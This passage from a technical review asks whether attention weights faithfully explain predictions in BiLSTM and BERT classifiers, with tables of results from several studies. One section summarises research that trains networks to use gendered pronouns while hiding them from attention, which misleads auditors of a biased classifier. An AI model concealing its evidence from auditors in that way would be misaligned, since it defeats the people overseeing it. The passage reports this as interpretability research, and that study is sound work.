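A short calculation shows why a large weight can have little effect. Let o be the attention layer's output and h the vector at a position with weight α. Removing that position and rescaling the rest changes the output by

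α (o − h) / (1 − α)

A position with a weight of 0.5 has no effect if its vector equals the average. The effect depends on how much the vector differs from the others, which a heat map doesn't show.

Serrano and Smith then removed positions one by one from the top of a ranking until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared the ranking by attention weight with a random order, a ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, and a ranking by the gradient times the weight. In every network with an encoder before the attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking on at least 1.6 times as many texts as it needed more.

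As in Clark and colleagues' gradient test, the gradient with respect to a weight doesn't depend directly on the size of that weight. A ranking by gradients therefore leaves out the weights, yet it often did better than a ranking by weights alone. This resembles the problem that weighted lengths address in BERT, but gradients also have the advantage that they are computed from the decision they are meant to explain.

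With recurrent encoders, the predicted class often changed only after most positions had been removed. With convolutional encoders, which mix each word only with its close neighbours, it changed much sooner, and without an encoder it changed sooner still. Attention weights then did about as well as gradients, or better. Serrano and Smith infer that recurrent encoders spread the evidence from a few words over many positions.

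### Alternatives that a network can learn

Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the correlation results but objected to adversarial attention weights inserted by hand for each text. They argued that a fair test needs alternative weights that come from a trained network, and a task that requires attention.

"Attention is not not Explanation" tests whether a network needs learned attention by training versions with uniform attention weights. On the AG News dataset, the uniform version had an F1 score of 0.960, compared with 0.964 for learned attention. The paper drops this dataset and another news dataset because weights that the network doesn't need can't explain its predictions.

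They also trained eight networks from different random starting points to see how much attention varies without any adversary. The weights were quite stable on SST, but for patients without diabetes they varied so much that Jain and Wallace's adversarial weights look less remarkable.

The main test used an adversary, a second network with the same design, trained to make predictions close to the original network's but with attention weights far from the original ones. The last step was to use both sets of weights in a simpler network that processes each word separately. If weights mark informative words, they should help this network too. The table gives the F1 scores.

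| Task | Original network | Uniform weights | Adversary | Simpler network, original weights | Simpler network, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The adversaries in the fourth column match the original network's scores while using clearly different weights (an average divergence of 0.41 to 0.51). Jain and Wallace's central observation therefore holds under the stricter test, though Wiegreffe and Pinter found that the earlier method had greatly exaggerated how easily one can change the weights.

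The last column, which uses adversaries trained to differ even more, is harder to interpret. Except on anemia, the adversary's weights are much less useful to the simpler network than the original ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that attention weights from normal training carry meaningful information about words. But the adversary's BiLSTM could have moved the evidence to the positions of uninformative words, where the simpler network has no access to it. The adversary's weights would then accurately show which positions it draws evidence from, even though they are misleading about the words themselves.

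*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train such adversaries for question answering and entailment but didn't obtain different weights. The results on classification may therefore not hold for tasks with more specific answers, though a failed search doesn't prove that no alternatives exist.

### Training attention to hide a word

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained networks to use certain words while giving them little attention. They added a penalty to the training objective:

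−λ log(1 − total weight on the forbidden words)

With half the weight on forbidden words, the penalty is 0.69λ. With 1% on them, it is 0.01λ.

One task was to identify the gender of the person in a biography, with gendered pronouns as the forbidden words. Without the penalty for attending to these words, a BiLSTM put 96.8% of its attention on them. With the penalty, the share was practically zero, yet accuracy was still 100%. A BiLSTM trained on texts with the pronouns anonymised reached only 63.3% accuracy, so the penalised network must have been using the pronouns.

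Recurrent connections make this possible by carrying information about a pronoun to neighbouring positions. But a network that applied attention directly to word vectors, without recurrent connections, also reached 99.2% accuracy with only 0.8% of its attention on the pronouns. Pruthi and colleagues found that when information about the forbidden words can't reach other positions, networks tend to make the vectors of those words longer. If the other vectors have length 1, a vector of length 100 with a weight of 0.008 would contribute 0.8, nearly as much as all the other words together. Measuring weighted lengths would reveal these longer vectors, but not the information carried by recurrent connections.

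Hiding the evidence can lower accuracy. In another task, Pruthi and colleagues added a random Wikipedia sentence to each film review and penalized attention to the review. The BiLSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 60.6%, and with a stronger penalty the network without recurrent connections did no better than guessing.

They also tested BERT-base. To keep forbidden words from passing information to other words, they blocked attention between the two groups in every layer and let only [CLS] attend to both. The penalty applied to attention from [CLS] to the forbidden words, either averaged over the heads or taken from the head that gave them the most weight. They report that the method greatly reduced attention to the forbidden words across most tasks and networks.

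Manipulated attention weights could mislead people who audit a model. People who saw such weights from a biased occupation classifier believed that it didn't rely on gender. The experiments show that a low attention weight doesn't prove that a network ignores a word, but they don't establish that ordinary training produces the same kind of concealment.

### What carries over to BERT

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that most of this evidence comes from recurrent networks with a single attention layer. In a BiLSTM, the recurrent connections move information between positions, and attention only combines the results at the end. Uniform weights can therefore do nearly as well as learned ones. In BERT, attention is the only route between positions, so making the weights uniform would remove much more.

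The closest equivalent in a fine-tuned BERT is the [CLS] row of the last layer, the final step before classification. But each of the 12 heads has its own such row, and the residual connection adds the information already gathered at [CLS]. Changing a weight in a lower layer also changes the queries and keys above it, so attention in later layers can change too. There is therefore no reason to expect the same correlations or percentages in BERT.

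In both Jain and Wallace's and Serrano and Smith's experiments, attention weights were a better guide to importance when each position still represented a single word. They should therefore be a weaker guide in BERT's upper layers, which attend to vectors that many layers have already mixed. In this respect, those layers are more like the recurrent networks in the experiments than the networks without an encoder.

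### Switching off and pruning heads

Experiments on transformers have mostly changed whole heads rather than single weights. Kovaleva and colleagues disabled heads in fine-tuned BERT models by replacing their attention weights with uniform ones. Disabling one well-chosen head improved the score on the paraphrase task MRPC by up to 1.2 percentage points, and disabling all 12 heads in the first layer improved it on the entailment task RTE by 3.2 points.

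The gains are less impressive than they sound. MRPC has 408 development examples, so if the gain was measured on these, 1.2 points is about five examples. The largest gain among 144 heads will also be partly due to chance. The finding that disabling a head often did little harm is more robust.

A disabled head in this experiment still adds the plain average of the value vectors to the network. If disabling a head does no harm, the network can do without that head's learned weights, but it may still need the head. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) mention a related 2020 finding in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, that transformers can perform surprisingly well with fixed attention patterns that don't depend on the text. They take this as a sign that much of a network's predictive power lies in the value vectors and later layers.

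In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed up to 40% of the heads in a fine-tuned BERT and 20% of those in a translation model, without retraining and with no noticeable loss in performance. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads in an English-to-Russian translation model, and translation quality fell by only 0.15 points on the standard BLEU scale. The heads that remained longest tended to have recognisable roles, such as attending to a neighbouring word or a grammatical relation.

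Voita and colleagues continued training while they removed heads, so the remaining heads could adapt to compensate. Their experiment shows how few heads the translation model needs after adapting, but not that the other 38 were unused beforehand. Michel and colleagues' test comes closer to showing whether heads were in use before removal, because the remaining weights stayed the same.

Even without retraining, other heads can compensate for a removed one. Suppose two heads each add 2 to a score, and the classifier predicts "positive" if the total exceeds 1. Removing either head leaves a score of 2 and the same prediction, but removing both changes it. Both heads carry the relevant information, but testing them one at a time makes both look unimportant. Value Zeroing has the same limitation for tokens.

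Average accuracy can also hide changes. If removing a head corrects five predictions and spoils five others, accuracy stays the same although the head affected ten texts. When removal does lower accuracy, the reason is still unclear, because later layers may have relied on a nearly constant vector from the head rather than on information about the text. Replacing the head's output with its average over many texts would help to distinguish the two cases.

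Removal experiments are nevertheless the better test of what a network depends on. Khan and colleagues found with ModernBERT that the amount of attention a head gives can be a very poor predictor of the effect of disabling it.

### Removing words from BERT

A study by You and colleagues tested several attribution methods on BERT-base, fine-tuned for SST and IMDB, against a leave-one-out reference. For the reference, they masked one token at a time so that no position could attend to it, and measured how much the predicted class's score changed.

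The tests covered attention rollout, integrated gradients and two forms of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), AttnLRP and CP-LRP. LRP starts with the output score and divides it among the inputs of each layer, working back to the words. In an attention layer, the output is a product of weights and value vectors. AttnLRP splits the score equally between the two and passes the weights' share back through the softmax to the queries and keys. CP-LRP treats the weights as fixed numbers and gives the whole score to the value vectors.

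The table gives each method's average correlation with leave-one-out and its score in a test that removes more and more tokens. A method scores higher in this test if the prediction changes when its highest-ranked tokens are removed but not when its lowest-ranked tokens are removed.

| Method | Correlation, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Removal score, SST | Removal score, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
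| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

Rollout scores have almost no correlation with the effect of removing a word. CP-LRP does much better on SST. It still uses the attention weights to divide credit among the tokens, in proportion to weight times value, and leaves out only the credit for producing those weights, so its result doesn't show that attention weights are unimportant. You et al. attribute AttnLRP's weaker result mainly to its linear approximation of the softmax step, which can miss the large effect of removing a word. On SST, holding the weights fixed helped most in the middle and later layers.

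Another problem with AttnLRP's equal split is that the credit it assigns can depend on the order of a calculation, even when the result doesn't. For example, if a program computes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 by first multiplying 2 by 3, the method gives 2, 3 and 4 credits of 6, 6 and 12. If the program first multiplies 3 by 4, the credits are 12, 6 and 6. Leave-one-out gives each number 24 in both cases, because setting any one of them to zero makes the product zero.

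Leave-one-out isn't a perfect reference either. On IMDB, its ranking has a removal score less than half those of the LRP methods. Redundancy is a likely reason. If a long review calls a film both "awful" and "dreadful", leave-one-out may rank both words too low. You et al. also note that masked texts may differ from anything the network saw in training.

### Learning which weights match human judgements

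*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) replaces fixed rules such as rollout with a small trained network, ExpNet. For each token, ExpNet takes 24 attention weights from BERT-base's last layer, one from [CLS] to the token and one from the token to [CLS] in each of the 12 heads. It outputs the probability that the token is important. The network has one hidden layer of 16 units and a total of 417 parameters.

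A word is "important" here if a person would mark it as a reason for the label. The data cover hate speech (HateXplain), sentiment (SST-2) and grammatical acceptability (CoLA). People marked the words in HateXplain, while a language model marked them in most of the training texts for the other two tasks. Mihaila trained ExpNet on two tasks and tested it on the third, for each combination, using only texts that BERT had classified correctly. The table gives F1 scores for matching the marked words.

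| Method | SST-2 | CoLA | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Last layer's weights, averaged over heads | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Attention rollout | 0.133 | 0.347 | 0.356 |
| Best of the established methods | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

ExpNet has the highest score on every task, but the comparison favours it. It can mark any number of tokens, whereas each established method marked a fixed number (3 for SST-2, 15 for CoLA and 9 for HateXplain). CoLA texts average about 11 tokens in Brunner and colleagues' data, so marking 15 would usually cover the whole sentence. This would explain why the established methods score almost the same on CoLA, and why random choice beats them all. With a measure that uses only the ranking of the tokens, some gradient-based methods do slightly better than ExpNet on CoLA and HateXplain.

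The scores measure plausibility, not faithfulness. Half of ExpNet's inputs are the last-layer weights from ordinary tokens to [CLS]. These weights can't affect BERT's prediction, because they change only the final vectors of the ordinary tokens and the classifier uses only the final vector of [CLS]. Yet on HateXplain, a version of ExpNet with just these weights scored 0.503, while a version with just the weights from [CLS], which do affect the prediction, scored 0.484.
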